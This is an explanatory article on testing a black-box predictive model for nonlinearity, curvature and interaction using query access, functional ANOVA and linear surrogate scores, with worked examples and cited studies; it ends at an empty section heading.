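# Checking from the outside whether a model's predictions depend nonlinearly on its inputs

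## What it means for a prediction to depend nonlinearly on an input

A predictive model takes a list of numbers that describe a case, such as the floor area, age and location of a flat, and returns another number, such as the expected rent. Seen from the outside, the model is a function. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, write it as a rule f that a learning algorithm obtains from data and that turns each input vector x = (x1, …, xp) into a prediction f(x). This rule is the prediction function. The prediction depends linearly on the inputs if f is a constant plus a weighted sum of them, and nonlinearly if it is anything else. (Mathematicians call such a function affine and reserve "linear" for the case without the constant. Statisticians are usually less strict.)

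Anyone can read a short formula and see whether its prediction depends linearly or nonlinearly on an input. This is rarely practical with a neural network or an average of several hundred decision trees, even for someone who has the weights. An investigator can then treat the model as a black box, which means using only its inputs and predictions, even if more is known about it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes black-box access as designing inputs, querying the system with them and analysing the outputs, in contrast to white-box access, which includes the weights and activations.

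Query access means being able to choose a model's inputs and see the prediction for each. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that this lets an auditor try situations that have not yet arisen. Someone with only logged data, meaning recorded predictions on inputs that somebody else chose, can examine only the combinations of inputs that happened to occur. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators of the most advanced AI systems often get little more than query access.

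Surrogate models and feature attribution are more common ways of explaining a black box than a direct check for linearity. A surrogate model is a simpler model that someone fits to the black box's predictions and studies in its place. Feature attribution splits one prediction into contributions credited to the inputs. SHAP is the best-known attribution method.

### Why it matters whether a model is linear

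In a linear model, one number fully describes an input's effect on the prediction. If the rent model adds 15 euros per square metre, it does so for small flats and large ones, old and new. Scholbeck and colleagues discuss this in terms of marginal effects, meaning the change in prediction that follows a given change in an input. An input's marginal effect in a linear model is the same across the input space, so averaging it over many cases loses nothing. In a nonlinear model, the average may fit none of the cases. If an input raises the prediction by 6 for half the population and lowers it by 6 for the other half, the average effect is zero, and a reader of that average would conclude that the input has no influence. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore argue against a single global average for nonlinear models and prefer separate averages for regions where the effects are similar.

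A model's name doesn't reliably show whether its predictions depend nonlinearly on an input. A linear regression that includes the square of an input is linear in its coefficients but nonlinear in that input. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, so the same change in an input moves the predicted risk much more for a patient near 50% than for one near 1%, even though the input's coefficient is fixed.

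### Four claims that share one wording

"The prediction is linear in floor area" can mean at least four things, and a model can satisfy some of them but not others.

A model is jointly linear if its prediction is a constant plus a weighted sum of all its inputs: f(x) = b0 + b1·x1 + … + bp·xp. If this holds, the equation fully describes the model's shape.

A model has a constant slope in one input xj if f(x) = b·xj + g(the other inputs), where g can be any function. For example, each extra square metre of floor area adds 15 euros in every district and every type of building, even if the effect of the building's age is strongly curved. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), a paper on models built from simple if-then rules, describes a weaker property. It calls a function "additive" in xj if the function is the sum of one part that depends only on xj and another that does not depend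 on xj. Constant slope also requires the part for xj to be a straight line. If every input has a constant slope, the model is jointly linear.

Straightness at every setting is a still weaker condition: f(x) = a(the other inputs) + b(the other inputs)·xj. When the other inputs are held fixed, the prediction follows a straight line in xj, but the slope can depend on the values of those inputs. For example, each extra square metre of floor area might add 12 euros to the prediction in the suburbs and 20 in the centre. Statisticians build varying-coefficient models, which *Tree-Structured Modelling of Varying Coefficients* (2017) credits to Hastie and Tibshirani, to have this form. In these models, each input has a linear effect, and other variables, called effect modifiers, change its coefficient.

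Straightness on average means that the model's partial dependence on xj is a straight line. The partial dependence at a given value of xj is the average prediction over a population of cases when xj is set to that value in all of them and their other inputs are left unchanged. A claim of straightness on average therefore always refers to a particular population of inputs, called the reference distribution.

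Each claim implies the ones after it, but none implies any before it. The last step is perhaps the least obvious, and the model x2²·x3 illustrates it when x3 is 1 for half the cases and −1 for the rest. For each case, the prediction is a parabola in x2, but half the parabolas open upwards and half downwards, so their average is flat.

The slope of a prediction with respect to an input can vary in two ways. Curvature means that the slope changes as the input itself changes, with the other inputs held fixed. Interaction means that the slope depends on the value of another input. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* defines xj and xk as interacting if the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂xj∂xk, squared and averaged over the population, is greater than zero. The corresponding quantity for curvature in xj is the ordinary second derivative ∂²f/∂xj². If the prediction is a straight line in xj at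 every setting of the other inputs, it has no curvature in xj, but xj may still interact with other inputs because the line's slope can differ between settings. Both are ruled out only if the slope is the same everywhere.

### The three-input example

The following function is small enough to check by hand and contains a linear term, a curved term and an interaction:

f(x) = 2·x1 + x2² + x1·x3

The three inputs are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. The slope in x1 is 2 + x3, the slope in x2 is 2·x2, and the slope in x3 is x1.

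| Input | Slope | Constant slope? | Straight at every setting? | Straight on average? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 + x3 | No | Yes | Yes, with slope 2 |
| x2 | 2·x2 | No | No | No |
| x3 | x1 | No | Yes | Yes, with slope 0 |

For any fixed value of x3, the prediction is a straight line in x1. The slope is 3 when x3 = 1, 2 when x3 = 0, and 1 when x3 = −1. The average slope over the population is 2, which is a fair summary for most cases. It is badly wrong for the about 2% of the population with x3 below −2, for whom the prediction falls as x1 rises.

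The slope for x2 changes with x2 itself, from −2 at x2 = −1 to 2 at x2 = 1. No other input affects this slope, so every case has the same parabola. The average over cases is also that parabola, so all three claims about a single input are false for x2.

The result for x3 is the most likely to mislead. Its partial dependence is the constant 1, which counts as linear with a slope of zero, yet x3 changes the prediction in practically every case, upwards when x1 is positive and downwards when x1 is negative. *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (2023) warns that when a significance test finds no nonlinearity, a separate test is still needed to check for any association. Even that would not be enough for x3 if both tests used only the average curve.

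Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) produced the same effect with a trained model in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*. They simulated data in which the target has a slope of −6 in one input when a second input is negative and +6 otherwise, and fitted a random forest of 500 trees to 1,000 cases. The partial dependence curve for the first input was almost flat, while the curves for individual cases clearly rose or fell.

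The model's prediction is linear in x1 and in x3 when the other inputs are held fixed, whatever their values, but it is not linear in x1 and x3 together. If x2 is 0 and x1 and x3 both rise from 0 to 1 to 2, the predictions are 0, 3 and 8, so the first step adds 3 and the second adds 5. Checking whether the prediction is linear in one input at a time will never detect this.

A few queries are enough to distinguish curvature from interaction. With x1 and x3 at 0, the predictions for x2 = 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 4. The prediction rises by 1 and then by 3, and the difference of 2 between these steps is curvature. With x2 at 0, raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the prediction when x3 = 0 and 3 when x3 = 1, and the difference of 1 is interaction. Differences like these also work for models that have no useful derivatives. A decision tree's predictions are flat between jumps, so its slope is zero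 almost everywhere, and, as Scholbeck and colleagues note, a step reveals a change only if it is wide enough to cross a jump.

### The variance budget

The example also allows an exact answer to how much of the model is nonlinear, with variance as the measure of "how much". The term 2·x1 has variance 2² = 4. The term x2² has variance 3 − 1 = 2, because the fourth power of a standard normal variable averages 3 and its square averages 1. The term x1·x3 has mean 0 and variance 1·1 = 1. The three terms are uncorrelated with one another, so the variances simply add up:

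4 (linear) + 2 (curvature) + 1 (interaction) = 7

The linear part therefore accounts for about 57% of the variation in the predictions, curvature for 29% and interaction for 14%. These shares depend on both the model and the population of inputs. For example, a wider spread of x3 alone would increase the interaction's share.

The general method behind this calculation is the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which writes a function as the sum of a constant, a main effect for each input, a term for each pair of inputs, and so on. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute these terms. The constant is the prediction averaged over all inputs. The main effect of an input is the prediction averaged over all the other inputs, minus the constant. The term for a pair is the prediction averaged over all inputs outside the pair, minus the constant and both main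 effects. In the three-input example, the constant is 1, the main effects are 2·x1, x2² − 1 and 0, and the only interaction is x1·x3, so x3 affects the prediction only through its interaction with x1.

Splitting the variance of a model's predictions into a sum of separate contributions depends on the inputs being independent. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) explains that when inputs are dependent, the components are only "hierarchically" orthogonal, meaning that an interaction is uncorrelated with the main effects of the inputs that make it up, but two main effects can be correlated with each other. For example, if a model is x1 + x2, and its inputs each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, its predictions have variance 3. Of this, 1 comes from x1, 1 from x2, and 1 from their correlation, and there is no uniquely right way to divide that last part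 between the two inputs.

When inputs depend on each other, it also matters how predictions are averaged. In an example by Herbinger and colleagues, the model is 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4, where x3 is 1 or −1 with equal probability and x4 is normally distributed around x3. The slope in x4 is 2 everywhere, so the partial dependence on x4 is a straight line. Averaging only over the cases that actually have a given value of x4 produces a curve that bends. Cases with a high x4 tend to have x3 = 1, so the average of x3 rises from 0 at x4 = 0 to about 0.76 at x4 = 1 and 0.96 at x4 = 2. The curve therefore rises by about 2.76 over the first unit and 2.20 over the second. Since the model is linear in x4, the bend comes entirely from how x3 and x4 are related in the population.

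### The model and the world

All of these claims are about f, not about how rents, hospital costs or disease risks themselves behave. The function f can depend nonlinearly on an input when the real quantity depends on it linearly, or the reverse.

A model can be linear even when the relationship it is meant to capture is not. Molnar and colleagues generated a target from x1² + x2 − 5·x1·x2 plus noise and fitted a linear regression to it. The regression's partial dependence curves are necessarily straight, and a check for nonlinearity in the model would correctly find none. The model's high error on both training and new data is evidence that it misses part of the relationship.

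Conversely, a flexible model can easily be nonlinear in inputs that the target does not depend on. In another simulation, Molnar and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on 20 inputs unrelated to the target. The best possible prediction was a constant, but the trees overfitted a small sample and used the inputs anyway. Because such trees predict in steps, their predictions were nonlinear in those inputs.

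*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* describes how even a highly accurate model can contain strong interactions that are absent from the world when its inputs are closely correlated. If x1 and x2 are nearly equal in all the training data, then x1² and x1·x2 are nearly equal too, and the learning algorithm has little basis for choosing between them. A model that uses x1² has curvature but no interaction, while one that uses x1·x2 has an interaction but no curvature in either input alone. The two models give nearly the same predictions on realistic cases, but at x1 = 3, x2 = −3 they predict 9 and −9.

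*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measured the gap on a dataset of medical insurance costs. A neural network explained 87% of the variance in the actual costs, and an ordinary linear regression explained 78%. A linear surrogate fitted to the network explained 92% of the variance in the network's predictions, which makes the network look close to linear, but only 67% of the variance in the costs. The drop from 78% to 67% is surprisingly large. If all the fits were exact least-squares fits on the same population, 11 of the 13 percentage points that the network leaves unexplained would be linear in the inputs, and a network that had learned the task well should have captured them. Differences between training and test data, or an imperfectly fitted surrogate, may account for part of the drop. Eshbaugh's point that a network can learn a nearly linear function from highly nonlinear data, or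 a highly nonlinear function from linear data, does not depend on the drop's exact size.

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly accurate model with a perfectly faithful explanation cannot, without outside evidence, justify conclusions about how a phenomenon is structured. Accuracy measures only how well predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness measures only how well the explanation matches the model. The argument is convincing for causes and mechanisms, which is what they mean by structure. It is less convincing for the shape of a prediction function, because a model that matched the true relationship on every possible input would also share its curvature and interactions. In practice, nobody can confirm such a match beyond the cases with known outcomes, even though query access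 makes it easy to get predictions for cases far outside them.

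## Choosing the access, output scale, input population and tolerance

Whether a model counts as linear depends on choices the investigator makes before computing anything: what kind of output to use and on what scale, which population of inputs to consider, and how large a departure from a straight line to tolerate. Two people who choose differently can examine the same model and correctly reach opposite conclusions. Molnar and colleagues advise stating the goal of an analysis in detail before starting it, and note that people often don't.

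### What each kind of access permits

An investigator who can choose inputs freely and see numerical predictions can change one input, keep the others fixed and compare the results. This is enough to calculate all the differences in the three-input example.

Logged data rarely allow such direct comparisons. A landlord's records are unlikely to contain three flats that differ only in floor area, so the investigator has to correct statistically for other differences, such as age and location. Closely correlated inputs again make it hard to tell curvature from interaction. Some tests also need more predictions with logged data than with chosen queries.

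The form of the records also affects how accurate a check can be. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of two models, one predicting repeat offending and the other healthcare coverage. The simulated auditors received aggregate statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Even for a simple comparison between groups, common ways of reducing or anonymising the individual records could greatly increase the auditors' errors. A check for linearity needs more detail than a group comparison. Auditors can learn almost nothing about the shape of f from group totals, and records without predictions describe only the population. Zaccour and colleagues also warn that synthetic records, which imitate the statistics of real ones, can add noise and lose outliers. The loss of outliers is a particular problem for linearity checks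 because curvature is often easiest to see at the extremes.

Yes/no decisions reveal much less. Suppose a lender approves an application whenever the model's score is above zero. The scores x1 + x2 and (x1 + x2)³ then lead to the same approvals, so no number of queries can distinguish them, even though only the first is linear.

The investigator can still test whether the decision rule is a linear threshold, or halfspace, meaning that it approves a case exactly when some weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a fixed value. *Sublinear-query relative-error testing of halfspaces* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version of this test, which distinguishes linear thresholds from rules that are "ε-far" from them. A rule is ε-far if it disagrees with every linear threshold rule on at least a share ε of cases. If the input variables are independent standard normals or independent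 fair coin flips, the number of queries needed depends on ε but not on the number of variables. If the test has to work for any population of cases, the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

The standard test is uninformative when approvals are rare. A rule that approves one application in 1,000 disagrees with "refuse everyone" on only 0.1% of applications. Since "refuse everyone" is itself a linear threshold rule, the lender's rule passes any test with ε = 1%, whatever the shape of its set of approvals. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the disagreement by the share of applications that the rule approves. This stricter test can require more queries. For yes/no inputs, *Halfspaces are hard to test with relative error* (2025) proves that the number of queries must grow at least roughly as fast as the logarithm of the number of inputs. For normally distributed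 inputs, Chen and colleagues give a test whose number of queries doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but the investigator must be able to draw approved cases at random and already know the share of approvals accurately.

More detailed outputs often help, but not always. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) measured this for a different question, whether a classifier treats men and women differently. The auditor saw either the decisions, the predicted probabilities or the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. For one neural network that predicted high incomes, the auditor needed an average of 2,349 queries to find too large a gap between the groups with decisions, 2,157 with probabilities and 708 with log-odds. When the auditor compared only people who actually had high incomes, decisions were usually enough to reach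 a conclusion, but the audit with log-odds remained inconclusive. These results aren't fully comparable, because a gap in average log-odds is a different quantity from a gap in decisions.

Log-odds are not always available. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places them in a "grey-box" level of access, above querying a system and reading its outputs. If a yes/no classifier returns an exact probability, anyone can calculate the log-odds from it. Rounding can make the result imprecise, since a reported probability of 0.99 could mean log-odds anywhere from 4.2 to 5.3.

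### Inputs that come in amounts

Checking whether predictions follow a straight line makes sense only for inputs that measure an amount. A line always fits the two points of a yes/no input, such as whether a flat has a balcony, so the only thing left to check is whether it interacts with other inputs. An input with several unordered categories, such as the type of heating, can't be checked for a straight line either, because numbering the categories 1, 2 and 3 would make the result depend on the numbering. The usual alternative is to measure the change in prediction between each category and a reference category. Scholbeck and colleagues prefer to start from each case's actual category, so that only one of the two predictions comes from an altered case.

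For text or images, an investigator can choose an attribute that comes in amounts and produce versions that differ in it. For a model that scores job applications, the investigator could write the same CV with two, four and six years of experience and compare the scores. For images, this is usually more useful than checking linearity in the brightness of individual pixels. The result applies only to the chosen attribute and the way it was changed. Brightening a photograph by adding a constant to every pixel, for example, may give a different curve from multiplying every pixel by a constant.

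### The output scale

A logistic regression is linear in its inputs when its output is measured in log-odds, but follows an S-shaped curve when the output is measured as a probability. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising them from 3 to 4 moves it only from 0.953 to 0.982.

The change of scale also creates interactions. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) points out that a treatment with the same effect on everyone's log-odds has different effects on their risks. If the treatment lowers the log-odds by 1, a risk of 50% falls by 23 percentage points and a risk of 4.7% falls by about 3. Any other input that affects the starting risk therefore interacts with the treatment on the probability scale, even though the model has no interaction in log-odds. *BELIEF in Dependence* (2022) likewise notes that generalized linear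 models, which include logistic regression, can impose interactions even when the analyst has specified only separate effects.

Taking the logarithm of the output can remove an interaction between inputs. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) gives the example of x1·x2, whose logarithm for positive inputs is log(x1) + log(x2). This sum is additive but still curved in each input. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls such an interaction "removable" and gives a simulated example in which the interaction is significant in a regression of the outcome but not in a regression of its logarithm.

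An increasing transformation of the output, such as the change from log-odds to probability, can't remove every departure from linearity, because it never changes whether the prediction rises or falls as an input increases. In the three-input example, the prediction rises with x1 when x3 is above −2 and falls with x1 when x3 is below −2. It also falls and then rises as x2 increases. No increasing transformation of the output can therefore make this model linear, or even additive. A change of direction is stronger evidence of nonlinearity than a change of slope, which such a transformation can sometimes remove.

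The best scale is usually the one on which people use the predictions. A hospital that adds up patients' risks to plan its beds needs probabilities. A researcher who wants to know whether a logistic regression could replace a neural network should work in log-odds. The scale of the inputs also matters, because a prediction that is nonlinear in income may be linear in its logarithm. However, rescaling each input separately can't create or remove an interaction.

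### The population of inputs

Suppose that f = x² and that x is normally distributed with mean m and variance 1. Writing x as m + z, where z is a standard normal variable, gives

f = m² + 2m·z + z²

The linear term 2m·z has variance 4m², and z² has variance 2. They are uncorrelated, so the best straight line accounts for 4m²/(4m² + 2) of the variance in the predictions. If the standard deviation is s instead of 1, the share is 2m²/(2m² + s²).

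| Mean of x | Standard deviation of x | Slope of the best line | Linear share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.67 |

The function is the same in every row, but a researcher would find no linear relationship by studying only the population around 0 and an almost perfect one by studying the population around 3 with a standard deviation of 1.

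The input population can also change how much of a model's variance appears to come from interaction. In the three-input example, the linear part accounts for 57% of the variance. If the mean of x3 moves from 0 to 2 and nothing else changes, the average slope in x1 rises from 2 to 4. The linear part then has a variance of 16 out of a total of 19, or 84%.

*Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) warns against ignoring the distribution of the inputs when fitting a line to a curve. An engineering paper, *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting* (2018), shows why by feeding different signals into one fixed nonlinear system. Normally distributed signals lie mostly near zero, so the best line follows the curve closely there. A sine wave spends much of its time near its extremes, so its best line fits better there and worse around zero.

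*Models as Approximations I* (2014) shows that the best linear fit depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the underlying function is nonlinear, which provides a rough check for nonlinearity. An investigator with logged predictions from two cities can fit a line to each city's data and compare the two. If the lines differ by more than sampling error, the model is nonlinear, provided that both fits include every input the model uses. Matching lines are weaker evidence of linearity, because a nonlinear model can give the same line in two populations by coincidence. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the idea to other kinds of regression. Under its definition, a model is well specified only if its fitted parameters would be the same for every acceptable distribution of the inputs.

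For most practical questions, the right reference distribution is the population on which people will use the model, which may differ from its training data. If there are several such populations, reporting a result for each is better than pooling them.

### Inputs that could not occur

With query access, it is easy to accidentally test a model on inputs that no real population contains. If floor area and number of rooms are correlated, raising the floor area of a one-room flat to 150 square metres produces a flat that probably never appeared in the training data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished school before they were born. A model may behave differently on such inputs than on realistic ones.

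Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to Boston house prices, and it explained about 92% of the variance in the test data. The average price was about 22.5 in the dataset's units. For a house with a predicted price of 6.0, the model predicted about −1,000 for one of the altered versions that SHAP uses to calculate its attributions. A linearity check on those versions would correctly find strong interactions in f, but it would be little help in understanding the model's predictions for real houses.

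Their random forest, which averages many decision trees, was much less affected. One likely reason is that its predictions are averages of training outcomes, so they can't go beyond the range of those outcomes, although they can still have the wrong shape. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) describes a forest trained on two correlated inputs, only one of which affected the target. The forest approximated this pattern only inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents that contains every training case.

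Scholbeck and colleagues give a simpler example. They drew values of a single input x uniformly between −5 and 5, set the target to x² plus noise, and trained a random forest to predict it. They then raised x by 1 for each case and recorded the change in prediction. When x was above 4, this step went outside the training range, and the changes in prediction became irregular.

This can reverse a verdict. Suppose an idealised forest has learned x² perfectly up to x = 5 and predicts 25 for every larger x. Its prediction rises by 7 from x = 3 to 4, by 9 from 4 to 5, and by 0 from 5 to 6. The curve appears to bend upwards over the first two steps, as x² does, but sharply downwards over the last two.

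Scholbeck and colleagues list several ways to detect such inputs:

- **Convex hull.** Linear programming can efficiently determine whether a point lies inside the convex hull of the training data. The hull may include large empty areas, however, especially when there are many inputs or they are correlated.
- **Density and outlier scores.** These measure how many known cases lie close to a point. One such score, the local outlier probability, runs from 0 to 1, but it relies on assumptions about how the data cluster.
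- **A classifier.** In a method by Hooker, the investigator generates artificial cases uniformly across the range of the inputs and trains a classifier to distinguish them from the real ones. A point counts as extrapolation if it is more likely to be artificial than real.

The classifier's threshold can flag many real cases. If x is a standard normal variable and the artificial cases are uniform between −3 and 3, the probability that a point is artificial is 0.29 at x = 0 and 0.76 at x = 2. The method would flag every value beyond about ±1.3, which includes 19% of the real cases. With many inputs, the artificial cases also leave most of the space empty, so the classifier performs poorly. Hooker's refinement uses a classification tree that replaces the count of artificial cases in each region with the number expected from the region's volume.

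All these methods need a sample of realistic inputs. Outside investigators often don't have the training data and must use a substitute, such as public records. They can check for extrapolation as Borgonovo and colleagues do, by plotting the distribution of predictions for altered cases with and without restrictions on the alterations. A long tail that appears only without the restrictions is a sign of extrapolation.

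To limit extrapolation, Scholbeck and colleagues suggest leaving out any case that already lies in an extrapolation area. If only the altered version does, they suggest shortening the step until it no longer does. Molnar and colleagues recommend taking new values from the observed data or its quantiles instead of an evenly spaced grid, because many grid values for a skewed input fall in the gap between ordinary cases and outliers. This reduces extrapolation in individual inputs but doesn't prevent impossible combinations of them.

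Borgonovo and colleagues restrict which combinations of inputs they test. They transform each input to a normal distribution, predict it from the other inputs, shuffle only the prediction errors among the cases and transform the results back. If a Gaussian copula correctly describes the dependence between inputs, the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones. In the Boston regression, freely shuffling a zoning variable increased the model's squared error by about 220, while the restricted shuffle increased it by about 0.72.

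Molnar and colleagues point out that extrapolating to unrealistic inputs can be the correct choice when the question is how a model responds outside its usual data. A safety engineer may care most about those cases. The report of such a check should say that it covers them.

### The tolerance

Tree-based models predict in steps, so any such model that responds to an input fails an exact test of linearity. Suppose a rent model's prediction jumps by 30 euros every 2 square metres. It then stays within 15 euros of a line that rises by 15 euros per square metre. Between 50, 51 and 52 square metres, the prediction may stay the same and then rise by 30 euros, which looks like extreme curvature, but between 50, 60 and 70 square metres it rises by 150 euros each time and looks perfectly straight. Whether to call this model linear depends on whether a deviation of 15 euros matters.

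The investigator should decide in advance how large a departure from linearity matters, in the units of the prediction. A sensible choice is the smallest difference that would change what someone does with the prediction. The share of variance explained by a linear fit can't replace this threshold, because a line can explain most of the variance and still be far off for some inputs. For f = x², where x has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the best line is 6x − 8. It explains 95% of the variance, but at x = 6 it gives 28 instead of 36, so it is inadequate if an error of 8 matters.

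A tolerance in one set of units may have no fixed equivalent in another. For example, a 0.02 difference in probability corresponds to a difference of 0.08 in log-odds between probabilities of 0.50 and 0.52, but 1.12 between 0.97 and 0.99. Pitsiorlas and colleagues set separate thresholds for probabilities and log-odds for this reason.

It also helps to specify how many cases may exceed the tolerance. For example, an investigator might call the rent model linear in floor area if, for at least 95% of the flats advertised in a city last year, changing the area by up to 10 square metres never moves the prediction more than 20 euros from a straight line. It is better to set these numbers before seeing the results, because an investigator who sets them afterwards can choose values that give almost any verdict.

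Even with a fixed tolerance, a test can be inconclusive. The fairness audits by Pitsiorlas and colleagues permitted a gap of 5 percentage points between groups. When the real gap was about 17 points, the auditor detected the violation in all 20 runs, after about 200 decisions on average. When it was 7.5 points, 80% of the runs used all 3,362 available cases and were still inconclusive. An investigator who estimates a departure from linearity from a limited number of cases faces the same difficulty, so the plan should also specify what happens if the result is inconclusive.

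## Measuring how much of the model a linear fit reproduces

Once an investigator has settled the output scale, the input population and the tolerance, the simplest check is to imitate the model with a linear one and measure how good the imitation is. This takes four steps:

1. Draw a few thousand inputs from the reference distribution. Logged data also work if they come from that distribution.
2. Record the model's prediction for each input.
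3. Fit an ordinary linear regression to part of the sample, with the model's predictions in place of real outcomes.
4. On the remaining cases, calculate R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the regression) / (variance of the predictions).

The regression is a linear surrogate for the model, and R² measures its fidelity. Eshbaugh calls the R² of the best linear surrogate the linearity score. This score describes the model over a whole population, whereas local surrogates such as LIME approximate a model only near one case.

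The last step needs new cases because a regression fits its own training cases too well. A regression fitted to 101 cases, using 20 inputs that have nothing to do with the output, still reproduces on average 20% of the variance in those cases. On new cases its R² would usually be below zero, meaning it does worse than always giving the average prediction.

### A projection onto linear functions

The linearity score has a geometric meaning. Imagine every function of the inputs as a point in space, with the squared distance between two functions equal to their average squared difference over the reference distribution. The linear functions form a flat surface in this space, and least squares finds the point g on that surface nearest to f. This is a projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane. "Perpendicular" here means uncorrelated: the residual, f − g, averages zero and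 has no correlation with any input. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

Var(f) = Var(g) + Var(f − g)

and the linearity score is Var(g)/Var(f).

Since g is the nearest linear function, no other weights can raise the score. A score clearly below 1 in a large sample therefore shows that f is not linear in the inputs supplied to the regression. A score of exactly 1 means f matches a linear function on practically every case in the reference distribution, but f may differ from that function elsewhere.

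In the three-input example, f = 2·x1 + x2² + x1·x3, the inputs are independent, so each coefficient of g is the covariance between f and that input, divided by the input's variance. The coefficient of x1 is 2. The coefficient of x2 is the average of x2³, and that of x3 is the average of x1·x3², both of which are 0. The best linear surrogate is therefore 1 + 2·x1. Its variance is 4 and the variance of f is 7, so the linearity score is 4/7, or about 0.57.

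This surrogate gives no weight to x2 and x3. Anyone who looked only at its coefficients would conclude that these two inputs don't matter, and the score of 0.57 is the only sign that they would be mistaken.

Engineers have long used R² as a warning of this kind in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a computer simulation's output responds to its inputs. In a standard method, described in textbooks by Andrea Saltelli and colleagues, the analyst runs the simulator on random inputs and regresses its output on them. To make the coefficients comparable, the analyst multiplies each one by its input's standard deviation and divides by the output's. If the inputs are independent, the squares of these standardised coefficients add up to R². In the three-input example, the coefficients are 0.76, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 0.57. A ranking of the inputs by these coefficients reflects only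 the share of the output's variance given by R², so a low R² is a reason to use another method.

### Separating curvature from interaction

A low linearity score can come from curvature or interaction, and an additive surrogate can separate the two. It has the form g1(x1) + … + gp(xp), where each term can be a curve of any shape but depends on only one input. One way to fit it is to divide each input's range into intervals and estimate a level for each. Another is to add up many small decision trees, each using a single input. Accumulated local effects, which build a curve from averages of small changes in the prediction, can also supply the terms.

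Every linear function is also additive, so the best additive surrogate fits at least as well as the best linear one. The increase in R² from the linear to the additive fit measures curvature, and the share of variance the additive fit leaves unexplained measures interaction. In the three-input example, the best additive surrogate is 2·x1 + x2², which has variance 6 and reproduces 6/7 (0.86) of the model's variance. Curvature accounts for the increase of 2/7, and interaction for the remaining 1/7.

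This works only if the curves are flexible enough. Suppose the investigator restricts each curve to a straight line with one bend at zero. The best such curve reproduces about 1.75 of the 2 units of variance in x2², and the missing 0.25 ends up in the remainder. The investigator would then attribute 18% of the variance to interaction instead of 14%. A reasonable safeguard is to make the curves more flexible until R² on new cases stops rising.

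Correlated inputs cause a larger error in the opposite direction. The function x1·x2 is purely an interaction, but if x1 and x2 are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.5, the additive function 0.4·(x1² + x2²), plus a constant, reproduces 64% of its variance. With a correlation of 0.9, the best additive function reproduces 99%. The variance that an additive fit leaves unexplained can therefore badly understate how much the model relies on interactions. An additive surrogate with a high score may still be a good substitute for the model on realistic cases, but it is a poor guide to how the model would respond if x1 changed and x2 did not.

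### Linearity scores and predictive accuracy

Eshbaugh compared a neural network, an ordinary regression and a linear surrogate on medical insurance costs and several other datasets. The linearity scores were −0.01 for a synthetic task, 0.92 for medical insurance costs, 0.67 for concrete strength and 0.70 for California house prices.

The synthetic task shows that a linear fit can fail completely. The target was x·sin(x) plus a little noise, for x between −4 and 4. The network explained 98% of the variance in the target, while both linear models had an R² of about −0.01. The function takes the same value at x and −x, so the best line through it is flat and its exact R² is 0. An additive surrogate would reproduce this network perfectly, because the network has only one input and so can't contain an interaction.

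The surrogate's low accuracy on the medical data, 67% compared with 78% for the ordinary regression, is probably a copying error. One version of the paper gives 0.7835 in its table of results but 0.6659 in its text, and 0.6659 is also the linearity score for the concrete data. Another version also has 0.67 in its table. The higher figure is much more plausible because it would make the surrogate about as accurate as the ordinary regression.

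A simple calculation shows why they should be close. Suppose a network has learned its task perfectly, so that it predicts the average outcome for every combination of inputs. Whatever it fails to explain is noise that no function of the inputs could predict. The best line through the outcomes is then also the best line through the network's predictions, which gives

R² of the ordinary regression = linearity score × R² of the network

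For the medical data, where the network's R² was 0.87, the right-hand side is 0.92 × 0.87 = 0.80, close to the observed 0.78.

Eshbaugh mainly claims that a network's predictive advantage over linear regression often comes from the part of the network that a linear surrogate misses. For the concrete data, about a third of the variance in the network's predictions was nonlinear, and this part seemed to account for nearly all of the improvement. The claim is correct but less surprising than it sounds, because on a given population no linear function can predict outcomes better than the best linear regression, so any advantage over that regression must come from the nonlinear part. For the same reason, a linear surrogate can at best match a linear regression trained directly on the outcomes.

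Only 8% of the variance in the medical network's predictions was nonlinear, but the network left 13% of the variance in costs unexplained, compared with 22% for the regression. A model that looks almost linear can therefore still have about two fifths less squared error than a linear model.

The nonlinear part can also make predictions worse. In a second California experiment, Eshbaugh trained the network only on the middle 80% of the income distribution. On new cases from that range, the network's typical error was 0.519, compared with 0.718 for the surrogate. On the 10% of cases with the highest incomes, outside the training range, the network's error rose to 0.927 and the surrogate's only to 0.841. The linearity score was about 0.65 in both groups, even though the nonlinear part reduced error in the first and increased it in the second.

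### Nonlinear models with high scores

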